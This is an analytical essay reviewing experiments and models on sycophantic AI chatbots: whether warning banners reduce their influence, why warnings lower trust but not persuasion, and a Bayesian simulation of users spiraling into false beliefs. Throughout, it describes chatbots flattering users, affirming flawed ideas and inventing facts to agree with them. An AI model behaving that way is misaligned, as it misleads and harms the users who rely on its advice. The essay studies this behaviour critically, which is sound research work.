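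Some of the reported p-values are also puzzling. With about 650 people per group, a d of 0.11 should give a p-value near .05. The shorter warning's effect on performance trust has a p-value of .049, but the longer warning's effect is the same size and has a p-value of .011. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the correct value is closer to .05, several of the effects on perception only just reach significance. The effects on moral trust are large enough to be significant either way.

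### How much improvement could the experiment rule out?

A non-significant result can mean that a warning doesn't work or that the experiment was too imprecise to tell. To distinguish between these, Ibrahim and colleagues chose the smallest improvement they would consider meaningful, a d of 0.15, before they collected any data. They would conclude that a warning had failed only if the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) lay below 0.15, and that it had worked if the whole interval lay above zero. Any other result would be inconclusive.

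The paper reports the intervals, so we can apply this rule to each result. An improvement here means feeling less in the right or being more willing to repair the relationship.

| Outcome and label | Estimated improvement | Largest improvement in the interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right, AI disclosure | 0.05 | 0.15 | On the borderline |
| Feeling in the right, sycophancy warning | 0.08 | 0.19 | Open |
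| Feeling in the right, warning with harms | 0.09 | 0.20 | Open |
| Repair, AI disclosure | 0.03 | 0.14 | No meaningful improvement |
| Repair, sycophancy warning | 0.06 | 0.17 | Open |
| Repair, warning with harms | −0.01 | 0.09 | No meaningful improvement |

Four of these results are for the two sycophancy warnings, and only one of the four meets the researchers' own standard for showing that a warning failed. The title, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, is therefore stronger than the evidence. The abstract's wording, that warnings do "not reliably reduce" the influence, is closer to the findings.

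With about 650 people per group, the experiment was too small to reliably assess effects this small. Even a warning with no effect would fail to meet the standard about a quarter of the time, and a warning with a true effect of 0.08 would produce a significant result only about 30% of the time. To rule out a meaningful improvement, a study would need about 1,600 people per group if the estimate were 0.08, and about 2,100 if it were 0.09.

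*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a conclusive null result. Its researchers also set the smallest meaningful effect at 0.15, which was 3.7 points on their 100-point scale. They estimated that the AI label changed the chatbot's persuasive effect by 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval is well within 3.7 points of zero, so any effect of that label was very small. The estimate was this precise with only about 500 people per group, probably because the researchers measured each person's attitude both before and after the chat. Ibrahim and colleagues waited until after the chat to measure how strongly people felt they were in the right, so differences that existed before anyone saw a banner added noise.

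The experiment on British adults used 90% intervals, which are usual for this kind of test and narrower than 95% intervals. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment would still be inconclusive with 90% intervals. They would include improvements in feeling in the right of up to about 0.17 for the shorter warning and 0.18 for the longer one.

Averaging the results for the two sycophancy warnings, as if they were versions of a single warning, is a rough way to learn more from the same data. The average improvement in willingness to repair is about 0.03 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.12), which rules out a meaningful improvement. For feeling in the right, the average improvement is between 0.08 and 0.09 (interval about −0.01 to 0.18), which leaves open whether warnings reduce that feeling. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that warnings don't make people more willing to make amends, and weaker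 evidence that they don't make people less sure they're in the right.

The sentence about sycophancy may not account for all of that 0.08 or 0.09. The plain AI disclosure, which doesn't mention agreement, has an estimate of 0.05 for the same outcome, so the sycophancy sentence adds only 0.03 or 0.04. All of these differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect a larger study to find a strong effect.

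### Is the gap between perception and influence real?

Even if the warnings did reduce influence slightly, they might still have changed perceptions more. Showing this requires a direct comparison of the two effects, which Ibrahim and colleagues do not report. A significant effect on one and a nonsignificant effect on the other would not be enough, because effects of practically the same size, such as d = 0.11 and d = 0.09, can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

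We can roughly compare the warnings' effects on different outcomes. Each effect has a margin of error of about 0.11, so the difference between two effects would have a margin of about 0.15 if people's answers on the two outcomes were unrelated. Moral trust changed more than the other perceptions. For the shorter warning, the effect on moral trust was 0.10 larger than the effect on feeling in the right and 0.12 larger than the improvement in willingness to repair. For the longer warning, these gaps were 0.07 and 0.17. Only the 0.17 gap is larger than the margin. Answers from the same person are usually related, which could make the true margin somewhat smaller, but the gaps for objectivity and performance trust are also smaller than those for moral trust.

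A second set of experiments provides better evidence that the gap exists. Rathje, Ye and colleagues had already found that people often don't notice when a chatbot is sycophantic, and PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes their concern about users' "blindness to sycophantic AI". If people are misled because they don't notice the flattery, pointing it out should help. Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) tested ways to do this in *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*.

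In one experiment, with 940 people, the researchers tested a written warning. In another, with 650 people, they tested a video that showed the AI validating other people. People who read the warning have to take the researchers' word that the AI agrees too easily, while people who watch the video can see it happen to someone whose opinions they have no reason to defend.

In a pooled analysis of 3,982 people, these interventions lowered the AI's perceived objectivity by 0.23 standard deviations but reduced attitude change by only 0.04. (Both figures are values of g, which is almost identical to d in samples this large.) The effect on perceived objectivity is about twice what Ibrahim and colleagues found with their banners.

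This result is more informative than the banner experiment because the sample is larger. If half of the 3,982 people received an intervention and the separate experiments gave similar results, the margin of error on each effect would be about 0.06. The reduction in attitude change would then be at most about 0.10, below the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues considered meaningful. The gap between the two effects, 0.19, would be about twice its margin of error. These calculations are approximate, and the margins would be wider if the experiments disagreed. Still, such interventions probably change people's opinion of a sycophantic AI more than they change its effect on their attitudes.

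A true effect of 0.04, the pooled estimate, is well within the banner experiment's intervals for feeling in the right and for willingness to repair. The experiment's estimates of 0.08 and 0.09 for feeling in the right could be chance overestimates of an effect that small. However, the pooled estimate is for attitude change, which may not respond in the same way as feeling in the right.

In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, Marvel and Ju (2026) tested warnings in political discussions. Psychologists use "inoculation" to mean preparing people for a form of manipulation before they encounter it. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels did not reduce the tendency of sycophantic AI to make people overconfident about what they know. This is another null result, so its weight depends on how large an improvement the data rule out. It does suggest that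 the difficulty extends beyond quarrels, in which people have a strong personal reason to believe they were right.

### How much should a small drop in trust change behaviour?

Trust and behaviour are only loosely connected, which may make the gap less surprising. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested alerts about manipulative tactics in conversations with chatbots. Among its 150 participants, those who trusted AI more tended to comply more often, but the correlation was only .22.

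If this relationship is causal and also applies to sycophancy, neither of which is certain, lowering trust by 0.18 standard deviations would lower compliance by about 0.04 standard deviations (0.22 × 0.18). The 0.18 figure is the largest drop in the banner experiment, and 0.04 happens to match Ye, Kraut and Rathje's pooled estimate for attitude change. An experiment would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. So a warning that worked by lowering trust, and lowered it as little as these banners did, would look ineffective in almost any study.

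Warnings can also change behaviour without changing opinions. In the same study, an alert that appeared during the conversation, when it was needed, reduced compliance. The people who saw it neither flagged significantly more manipulative tactics nor reported being more aware of them. With about 30 people in each of its five groups, the study is too small to show that such alerts work in general.

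### Half of the influence, or none of it?

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on political persuasion, in which brief warnings cut a chatbot's influence by 48% on average. Orchinik and Rand used a general warning that was no more specific than a sycophancy banner, yet it cut the chatbot's influence by 46% on its own. They told participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information".

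Some of the conflict comes from how the researchers express their results. Orchinik and Rand's 48% reduction is relative to the chatbot's influence on people who saw no warning. In absolute terms, the warnings reduced attitude change by about 2 points out of 100. If attitudes varied about as much as they did in the British experiment, where 3.7 points equalled 0.15 standard deviations, then 2 points is about 0.08 standard deviations. This is almost the same as the sycophancy banner's effect on how much people felt they were in the right. One paper describes an effect of this size as halving persuasion and the other as no reduction in influence.

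Orchinik and Rand could express their result as a share because they asked for people's attitudes before and after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues had no measurement from before the chat and no group that used a less sycophantic chatbot. Their experiment shows only how people with different banners compared at the end, so we can't tell how much the chatbot had influenced any of them or what fraction of that influence the warnings left in place.

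How much of sycophancy's influence the banner removed depends heavily on what an unsycophantic conversation would have done. In the earlier live chat, people who talked to an approving chatbot felt about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to a disapproving one. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an assumed figure), the banner's effect of 0.08 standard deviations is about 0.12 points, or an eighth of that difference. Even an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations, the largest the intervals allow, would be 0.3 points, less than a third of the difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a banner does not remove most of the difference between approval and criticism.

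But a disapproving chatbot is an extreme comparison. If the approving chatbot made people feel only 0.3 points more in the right than a neutral one would have, a banner that removed 0.12 points would have undone 40% of the influence. The influence could also be close to zero. In the study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people who talked about a conflict with an agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used a neutral one, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in opinion change between their sycophantic and objective assistants. An experiment on warnings therefore needs to show first that its chatbot misleads people who see no warning, because otherwise there is no influence for the warning to reduce.

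The findings also appear to conflict partly because the studies differ in precision. Orchinik and Rand controlled for people's initial attitudes and combined two experiments, which made a small effect easier to detect. In their second experiment alone, with 1,216 people, the effect of the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .053).

Disclosures about persuasion may still work better than those about sycophancy. In the British experiment, the disclosure that quoted the chatbot's instructions had an effect of 0.25, which is outside all the intervals for the sycophancy banners. Marvel and Ju's result also comes from political discussions, so the subject matter alone probably doesn't explain why a warning worked in one case and not in the other. The most obvious remaining difference is that Orchinik and Rand's chatbot mostly argued against users, whereas a sycophantic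 chatbot agrees with them.

### When every reply is flattery

The chatbot in the banner experiment approved of everyone. This makes the experiment a clear test of whether a warning weakens the effect of flattery, but it also means that any loss of trust brought people closer to an accurate opinion of the chatbot, whether they had understood the warning or had simply become suspicious of everything on the screen. The experiment did not include a balanced chatbot, so it could not test whether the warning would also make people distrust one unfairly.

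Ordinary assistants give more mixed feedback. The baseline chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment favoured the user's leaning but also raised objections, and it made people more accurate and more confident in their final choices. A permanent warning banner would have appeared above the useful objections as well as the flattery.

Both sycophancy warnings made participants less likely to want to use the chatbot again for similar questions. If the chatbot approves of everything, that is probably good for users, because those who stop using it are no longer exposed to its flattery. The measures of influence don't capture this benefit. But if the assistant is like the baseline chatbot, people who avoid it could miss out on good advice. Participants only reported what they thought they would do, so it is unclear whether any of them would have stayed away.

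The average effect on feeling in the right has a similar problem, because the researchers did not record who was to blame in each quarrel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the participants had behaved badly. A larger experiment might find that a warning lowers the average rating of feeling in the right by 0.1 points, but at least three different reactions could produce that result.

| Reaction to the warning | Change among those at fault | Change among those not at fault | Average change |
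|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting only undeserved approval | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Doubting all approval equally | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Doubting only deserved approval | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The last reaction is plausible because conscientious people may take a warning about being wrong to heart even when they have done nothing wrong, while confident people may ignore it. In that case, the banner would have made matters worse, even though the study would report a success.

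The pooled figures from Ye, Kraut and Rathje have the same problem. Reducing attitude change may help if sycophantic agreement moves people towards more extreme attitudes, but a chatbot can also agree with someone whose opinion is well founded. We can't tell from a lower average whether the warning protected people from errors or weakened views that deserved support. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.23, but this does not show that people could tell the AI's objective replies from its flattering ones.

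Researchers could separate these reactions by extending the set of imagined dilemmas that Cheng and colleagues took from Reddit, in which the community had always blamed the poster. They could add dilemmas in which the community had sided with the poster, have the chatbot approve in both cases, and warn some participants about sycophancy. A useful warning would make people less sure of themselves in the first kind of dilemma without changing their confidence in the second. Factual questions would give a firmer standard than the community's judgment. Some participants should also use a chatbot that disagrees when it has good reason to, to test whether the warning leads people to dismiss its corrections.

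Such experiments would have to be much larger than the existing ones, or have each person judge many cases, because they would compare the warning's effect when agreement is deserved with its effect when agreement is undeserved. If each person judges only one case, detecting a difference between the two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues planned for 1,400 people in each comparison of a label with no label, so the equivalent test of selective doubt would need about 5,600.

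Chatbots can also be sycophantic without being instructed to flatter. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) study this in authentic multi-turn conversations, together with an intervention to improve people's AI literacy. They are particularly concerned about less knowledgeable users, who are least equipped to notice when an assistant agrees with their mistake.

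## Why might a warning lower trust but leave influence in place?

Warnings seem to change people's opinion of a sycophantic chatbot more than they change its effect on them. Trust and behaviour are only loosely connected, which may explain part of this gap, but researchers have also proposed more specific explanations. People may not notice sycophancy in their own conversations, or they may notice it and think they deserve the praise. Flattery may work even on people who recognise it. People may also assume that a warning is meant for others, or feel so well informed that they become less careful.

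No experiment appears to have tested these explanations against each other. Most of the evidence comes from studies without a warning, so it shows what is plausible more than what happened in the warning experiments.

### Missing it in one's own conversation

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two prediction models, each with four errors planted in its code. Students had 10–15 minutes per task and used a different GPT-4.1 chatbot for each. One, the agreeable chatbot, had instructions to affirm students' ideas even when they were flawed. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistakes.

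Students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing every error would have brought when they used the corrective chatbot. They achieved 5% with the agreeable one, which was statistically indistinguishable from none. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent. But they spent about 47% of their working time following bad advice from the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one.

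Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When asked to compare them, seven students described a difference related to agreement, five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone, and 12 had noticed no difference. Some blamed their own questions for the agreeable chatbot's poor help.

Students who knew about sycophancy in general were not clearly better at recognising it. In the interviews, 12 students described everyday chatbots that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree with them. Four of these 12 had recognised the problem during the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that people can accept a general warning and still fail to apply it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbots may have exaggerated the effects of sycophancy, and that 15 minutes is a short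 time to get to know a chatbot.

People seem to find sycophancy easier to spot in someone else's conversation. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read a stranger's chat with a chatbot that either flattered or challenged the stranger. Readers rated the flattering chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic, a very large difference. However, the questionnaire asked directly about flattery and disagreement, so readers knew what to look for. The students had no such help, so comparing the two groups doesn't prove that being part of a conversation makes flattery harder to notice. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) suggests that privacy also matters, because other people are rarely there to point out a chatbot's flattery.

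If people were influenced only because they failed to notice sycophancy, those who came to see the chatbot as less objective should have been less influenced. The label and video experiments show little sign of this. In the banner experiment, the question about objectivity referred to "this conversation", so at least some people who saw a warning had applied it to their own chat. But they may have become suspicious without recognising which replies were flattery. Researchers could test this by highlighting the sycophantic passages in some participants' transcripts. If those participants recognised the flattery and were still just as influenced, failure to notice could not be the main explanation.

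### Taking agreement as earned

People may instead notice that an assistant agrees with them and conclude that their argument must be good. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions began with a balanced overview, then argued only for the participant's side once that side was clear. The other two kept presenting both sides. One version of each kind also praised the participant. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale.

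| Tone | Argued for the participant's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Praise seems to have made agreement look insincere, while agreement in a neutral tone came across as more genuine than a balanced reply. If so, people may be most convinced by the sycophancy that looks least like flattery.

This evidence is modest. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = .033), but judging by the reported standard errors, neither tone shows a clear difference on its own. Participants also rated the praising versions as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). The effect on trust is indirect because it comes from a statistical model in which authenticity affects trust.

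Among participants whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism in their comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a man whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral tone did not attribute this to its programming, writing, "I think I was making good points". Another thought an AI could reasonably adjust its view if the user had "credible and valid arguments". Both men had noticed the agreement. A warning that chatbots agree too readily might not have changed their minds, because they could accept the warning and still think their own chatbot had agreed for good reasons.

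Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in opinions about self-driving cars, so their experiment is better evidence of how people interpret agreement than of how it influences them. Agreement could still protect an opinion, because participants whose chatbot took their side felt less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in its replies (2.09 against 2.75 on a combined measure).

If this explanation is right, warnings will have the least effect on people who are already sure of themselves. Researchers could ask people who had discussed a quarrel with a chatbot whether it would also have sided with the other person if that person had told the story. Someone who believes they earned the chatbot's approval should answer no. If most people answered yes but felt just as strongly that they were in the right, the explanation would be wrong.

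### When seeing through flattery is not enough

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while sycophancy may work by making people feel understood and cared for. Their warning banners did not significantly change those feelings. They cite a marketing study by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), which distinguishes a person's immediate reaction (their automatic attitude) from the opinion they reach on reflection (their explicit attitude).

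Chan and Sengupta had 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store, according to the researchers' university, HKUST in Hong Kong. To capture automatic attitudes, they gave some students only five seconds to answer questions about the store, according to Lifehacker Australia, while others could take their time. The students who had to answer quickly thought much better of the leaflet and of the store's sincerity. When people had time to reflect, they discounted the flattery, but their favourable first reaction seems to have survived alongside the more sceptical opinion.

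That first reaction may matter more later. In another experiment, described by HKUST (2010), students chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that had not flattered them, some immediately and others three days later. The immediate choice was meant to reflect their considered opinions, and the delayed choice their automatic attitudes. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* reports the overall finding that automatic attitudes have "more influential consequences" than considered ones.

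People's need to feel good about themselves may help explain the effect. Scientific American reports that flattery had a stronger automatic effect on people who had first criticised themselves and a weaker one on people who had first affirmed their own worth. Someone who consults a chatbot after a painful quarrel may be more like the people who had criticised themselves.

These findings fit the warning experiments only in part. Chan and Sengupta measured attitudes towards the flatterer, whereas the banner experiment also measured people's opinions of their own behaviour. Participants in the banner experiment rated how far they were in the right soon after the chat, with no five-second limit. People in the leaflet experiment did correct for flattery when they gave this kind of considered answer. The findings would therefore explain the banner results only if people also correct their opinion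 of the flatterer more readily than their opinion of themselves. That is plausible, because learning that a compliment was insincere reveals something about the flatterer but doesn't prove that the compliment was false.

If the distinction between automatic and considered attitudes explains why a warning lowers trust but not influence, a warning should affect quick answers less than slow ones, and the chatbot's influence should still be visible some days later. A follow-up study could test both predictions. The explanation would be less plausible if warnings affected quick and slow answers equally, or if the influence of sycophancy disappeared within three days.

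### A warning for other people

The third-person effect is people's tendency to think a message influences others more than it influences them. Ibrahim and colleagues propose it as another reason for the banners' weak effects, and compare it to preventive health, where people act on a risk only when they feel personally vulnerable. The banner addressed readers as "you", but the words "may agree" let them assume the chatbot wasn't doing this to them.

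This explanation is the least tested. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis from 2000 to support the general effect, but they did not ask participants whether they thought the chatbot would influence others more. People who wrongly believe they are immune to influence are also not necessarily easier to influence. The small drop in how objective the chatbot seemed "in this conversation" suggests that some people thought the warning applied to them, although most may have ignored it.

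To test this directly, researchers would ask participants how much the chatbot had changed their own opinion and how much it would change most people's. They would also need to measure opinions before and after the chat, because some participants would be right to say that the chatbot had not affected them. If the third-person effect is the reason, a warning would raise people's estimates of the chatbot's influence on others but hardly change their estimates for themselves. It could not be the reason if warned participants said they were as susceptible as anyone else and the chatbot still influenced them as much as it did unwarned participants.

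### Does feeling informed make people less careful?

A more troubling possibility is that warnings create new risks. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that labels may give users "a false sense of understanding of the system's mechanics". They write that such a sense has been shown to increase reliance on AI advice, but neither of the two studies they cite shows this.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. Participants then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts' assessment. The researchers varied how warm the assistant was and whether it related its arguments to the participant's work or hobbies. They did not explain how the AI worked or test a warning label.

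Participants who reported more familiarity with seven AI-related items followed the assistant's argument more often (a standardised coefficient of 0.18), even though they trusted its competence slightly less (−0.14). This correlation resembles the gap between trust and influence, but the familiar participants may have differed from the others in many ways. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants may have overrated their own judgement or followed the advice strategically, but describe both explanations as untested. They also note that their questionnaire may partly have measured confidence, and cite research using objective tests in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it.

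The experiment could not measure over-reliance either, because the budget question had no correct answer. Between 54% and 60% of those who first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, but nobody can say whether they were wrong.

In the other study, by Puppart and Aru, the Estonian students felt better informed after the lesson but accepted fewer of ChatGPT's answers. Even if the lesson gave them a false sense of understanding, it did not make them rely on ChatGPT more.

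The banner experiment provides evidence against a large backfire. The confidence intervals for the two sycophancy warnings allow for an increase of at most 0.03 standard deviations in participants' sense of being in the right, and a decrease of at most 0.12 in their willingness to repair. Both are below 0.15, the threshold the researchers set for a meaningful effect. Some people could still have become less careful while others became more careful, leaving the average almost unchanged. To find out, researchers would need to measure how well participants thought they understood the chatbot, test what they actually understood, and check whether those who overestimated their understanding relied more on bad advice.

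### Different causes, different remedies

A general notice addresses none of these causes very well. Each of them suggests something more specific.

| If people... | A more promising remedy might be... |
|---|---|
| Miss sycophancy in their own chats | Marking the sycophantic replies in their own transcript |
| Think they have earned the agreement | Showing how the assistant replies when the other person tells the story |
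| Feel the effects of flattery they have seen through | Removing the flattery before they read it |
| Think the warning is for others | Showing them how far their own opinion moved during the chat |
| Overestimate their understanding | Testing them on examples and telling them which they got wrong |

Unlike a general notice, feedback on a person's own transcript would identify particular replies and be hard to dismiss as someone else's problem. An AI model could probably mark the replies, since Rehani and colleagues found that models using their scale could also distinguish the highly sycophantic chatbots from the others. But the scale measures how a chatbot behaves, not whether the user was right, so a reply that supported a user for good reasons could also score high. Highlighting every high-scoring reply might only teach people to doubt all agreement.

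Retelling the story from the other person's side, as the ELEPHANT benchmark does to test models, could help users be more selective about which verdicts they trust. A verdict that stays the same deserves somewhat more weight, although it could be wrong both times. Users would have to describe the other person's view fairly, which may be difficult during a quarrel.

Either kind of feedback might come too late if flattery leaves an impression that correction cannot remove. In that case, changing the assistant's replies would be safer than explaining them afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that assistants could offer several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think through a situation before offering any validation.

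If some users already discount the usual amount of sycophancy, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, they may be misled mainly when an assistant is more sycophantic than they expect. Those users would gain more from learning that a particular assistant, or a new version of it, is unusually agreeable than from another general warning that chatbots tend to agree.

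## Could a perfectly rational user who knew about sycophancy avoid being misled?

All the explanations so far involve a human weakness, such as failing to notice flattery or mistaking it for earned praise. Suppose a user had none of these weaknesses, knew that chatbots can be sycophantic, and drew exactly the conclusions that the evidence justifies. Mathematical models suggest that this user would rarely become certain of something false. But they might not learn the truth either, because they would know that the chatbot selects its evidence but not what it left out.

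Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built what appears to be the first such model. They wanted to understand why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. For example, Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues asked whether faulty reasoning was to blame or even an ideal reasoner would be at risk.

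### A conversation in four steps

The model concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices a view, chosen at random in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts, which we can think of as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the false one.
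3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, it replies sycophantically, with whatever would most strengthen the view the user has just voiced, and invents the fact if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an answer by how much more likely the reply would be if that answer were true.

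The bot does not know the true answer and isn't trying to promote either answer. The user starts with no opinion (50%) and talks for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1.

A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial. Each fact they hear multiplies the odds by 1.5, so they become 99% sure of the false answer only after hearing 12 more facts for it than against it (1.5^12 is about 130). This happens in less than 1% of conversations with an impartial bot. It happens in half of conversations with a bot that is always sycophantic, because that bot's replies don't depend on the truth. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) reran the simulation with 50 rounds and found false certainty in 44.5% of conversations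 at π = 0.8.

The rate climbs so steeply because of feedback. A naive user who voices the false view hears agreement with probability 0.4 + 0.6π, which is more than half the time once π exceeds 1/6. Voicing the false view then tends to strengthen the user's belief in it, and a user who believes it more strongly voices it more often. Chandra and colleagues checked this by simulating a bot that invented facts at random instead of to please the user. That bot also misled users, but less often at every value of π above zero.

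They then restricted the sycophantic bot to true facts and found that it could still mislead a naive user by choosing which ones to mention. If neither of its two facts supports the user, this bot has to report one that doesn't. A false view therefore becomes self-reinforcing only when π exceeds about 0.42. The simulated rates of false certainty were lower than before, but they still increased with π and were significantly higher than those for an impartial bot even at π = 0.1.

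It is hard to know which value of π fits real assistants. Chandra and colleagues give a rough range of 50–70%, based on the 2025 benchmark SycEval. But Batista and Griffiths note that models in the same benchmark changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, so the rate of harmful agreement may be much lower.

### What an agreeing reply is worth

Suppose a user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the bot replies with a fact that supports this. A naive user reasons that such a fact has a 3/5 chance of turning up if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. They treat the fact as evidence favoring danger by 1.5 to 1, and their belief that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%.

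Now suppose the user knows that π = 0.5 and that the bot may invent facts. If vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the bot agrees with the user is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If they are safe, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The likelihood ratio is only 0.8 to 0.7, or about 1.14 to 1, so agreement raises the user's belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to just over 53%.

A disagreeing reply is stronger evidence than an agreeing one, because this bot disagrees only when it is being impartial. The chance of hearing a disagreeing reply is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if vaccines are safe and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if they are dangerous. This ratio of 1.5 to 1 is the same weight a naive user would give the reply, and it is enough to cancel about three agreeing replies.

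| User and bot (π = 0.5) | Weight of an agreeing fact | Weight of a disagreeing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Informed user, bot may invent facts | 1.14 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Informed user, bot limited to true facts | 1.38 to 1 | 1.71 to 1 |

If the bot can report only true facts, an informed user should give its disagreement more weight than a naive user does. A sycophantic bot would have reported a fact supporting the user's view if it had one, so its disagreement suggests that it had none.

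A useful disclosure would therefore teach people to discount only the assistant's agreement. Someone who responds to a general warning by doubting all replies equally will discount even the most informative ones. The sycophancy banners that researchers have tested mention unwarranted agreement, but they don't mention that objections from the same chatbot deserve serious consideration. This advice assumes that the chatbot objects only when the user is wrong, but real assistants can also object because they are mistaken or overcautious.

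### How often would an informed user become certain of a falsehood?

The informed user that Chandra and colleagues simulated has a harder task than the user in this example, because the simulated user does not know π. This user starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then uses the bot's replies to infer both how sycophantic it is and which answer is true. On average, the user learns a good deal about π. When π is high, the user realises that the bot is unreliable and stays close to 50%.

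These users reached false certainty far less often than naive ones, but sycophancy still made it more common. When the bot could invent facts, the rate of false certainty was significantly higher than with an impartial bot for π from 0.1 to 0.5. It declined from 0.6 onwards, because constant agreement is easy to detect. When the bot had to report true facts, the rate kept rising with π and was significantly higher than with an impartial bot once π reached 0.2.

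Informed users do not often spiral, though readers could easily take these results and the paper's title to mean that they do. The paper plots informed users on a different scale from naive ones, and Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small. With 10,000 conversations per setting, even a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% would be statistically significant. In Konigsberg's version, which counted only beliefs at the end of 50 rounds, fewer than 0.2% of informed users were certain of the false answer at every value of π.

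We can also derive a limit without any simulation. A user whose starting assumptions are correct must be right at least 99% of the time when they are 99% sure. So for every conversation in which they become certain that vaccines are dangerous and are wrong, there must be at least 99 in which they become equally certain and are right. Since both answers were equally likely at the start, this gives:

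P(certain of "dangerous" | vaccines are safe) ≤ P(certain of "dangerous" | vaccines are dangerous) / 99 ≤ 1/99

An informed user can therefore become 99% certain of something false in at most about 1% of conversations, no matter how the bot chooses its replies or how long they talk. If the user knows π, this limit holds at that value. If they instead start out treating all values of π as equally likely, the limit holds for the average across those values, so the rate could be above 1% at some of them.

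The limit is much looser for weaker beliefs. By the same reasoning, an informed user could become 90% sure of a falsehood in up to 1 in 9 conversations, and 75% sure in up to 1 in 3. The actual rates could be lower, but many people would skip a vaccination on much less than 99% certainty.

The same arithmetic explains "Bayesian persuasion", a result by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) that Chandra and colleagues use as an analogy. In the standard example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run can get 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. That percentage would be lower if the judge required more certainty.

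Chandra and colleagues point out that a small risk can still matter for a product with a billion users, since 0.1% of them is a million people. Their simulations support the claim that knowing about sycophancy does not remove the danger entirely, but also show that it would remove most of the danger if people could use that knowledge perfectly.

Surprisingly, informed users reached false certainty more often with the bot that reported only true facts than with the one that could invent them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective truth is harder to detect. Another reason may be that true facts carry more information even when a sycophantic bot selects them, as the weights in the table suggest. Users who learn more become certain more often, and a few of them will become certain of the falsehood by chance. On average, at least 99 users become certain of the truth for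 each one who becomes certain of the falsehood, so a higher rate of false certainty need not mean that the factual bot is worse.

### Hearing only one side of the conversation

The simulated user chooses what to say at random, so they sometimes argue for the answer they think less likely, which many real people don't do. This helps them discover whether the bot agrees with everything.

Suppose instead that an informed user always says vaccines are dangerous, and the bot agrees 70% of the time. We would expect this rate if vaccines were dangerous and π were 0.25 (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7), but also if vaccines were safe and π were 0.5 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The user cannot distinguish these two possibilities from any number of further replies to the same opinion.

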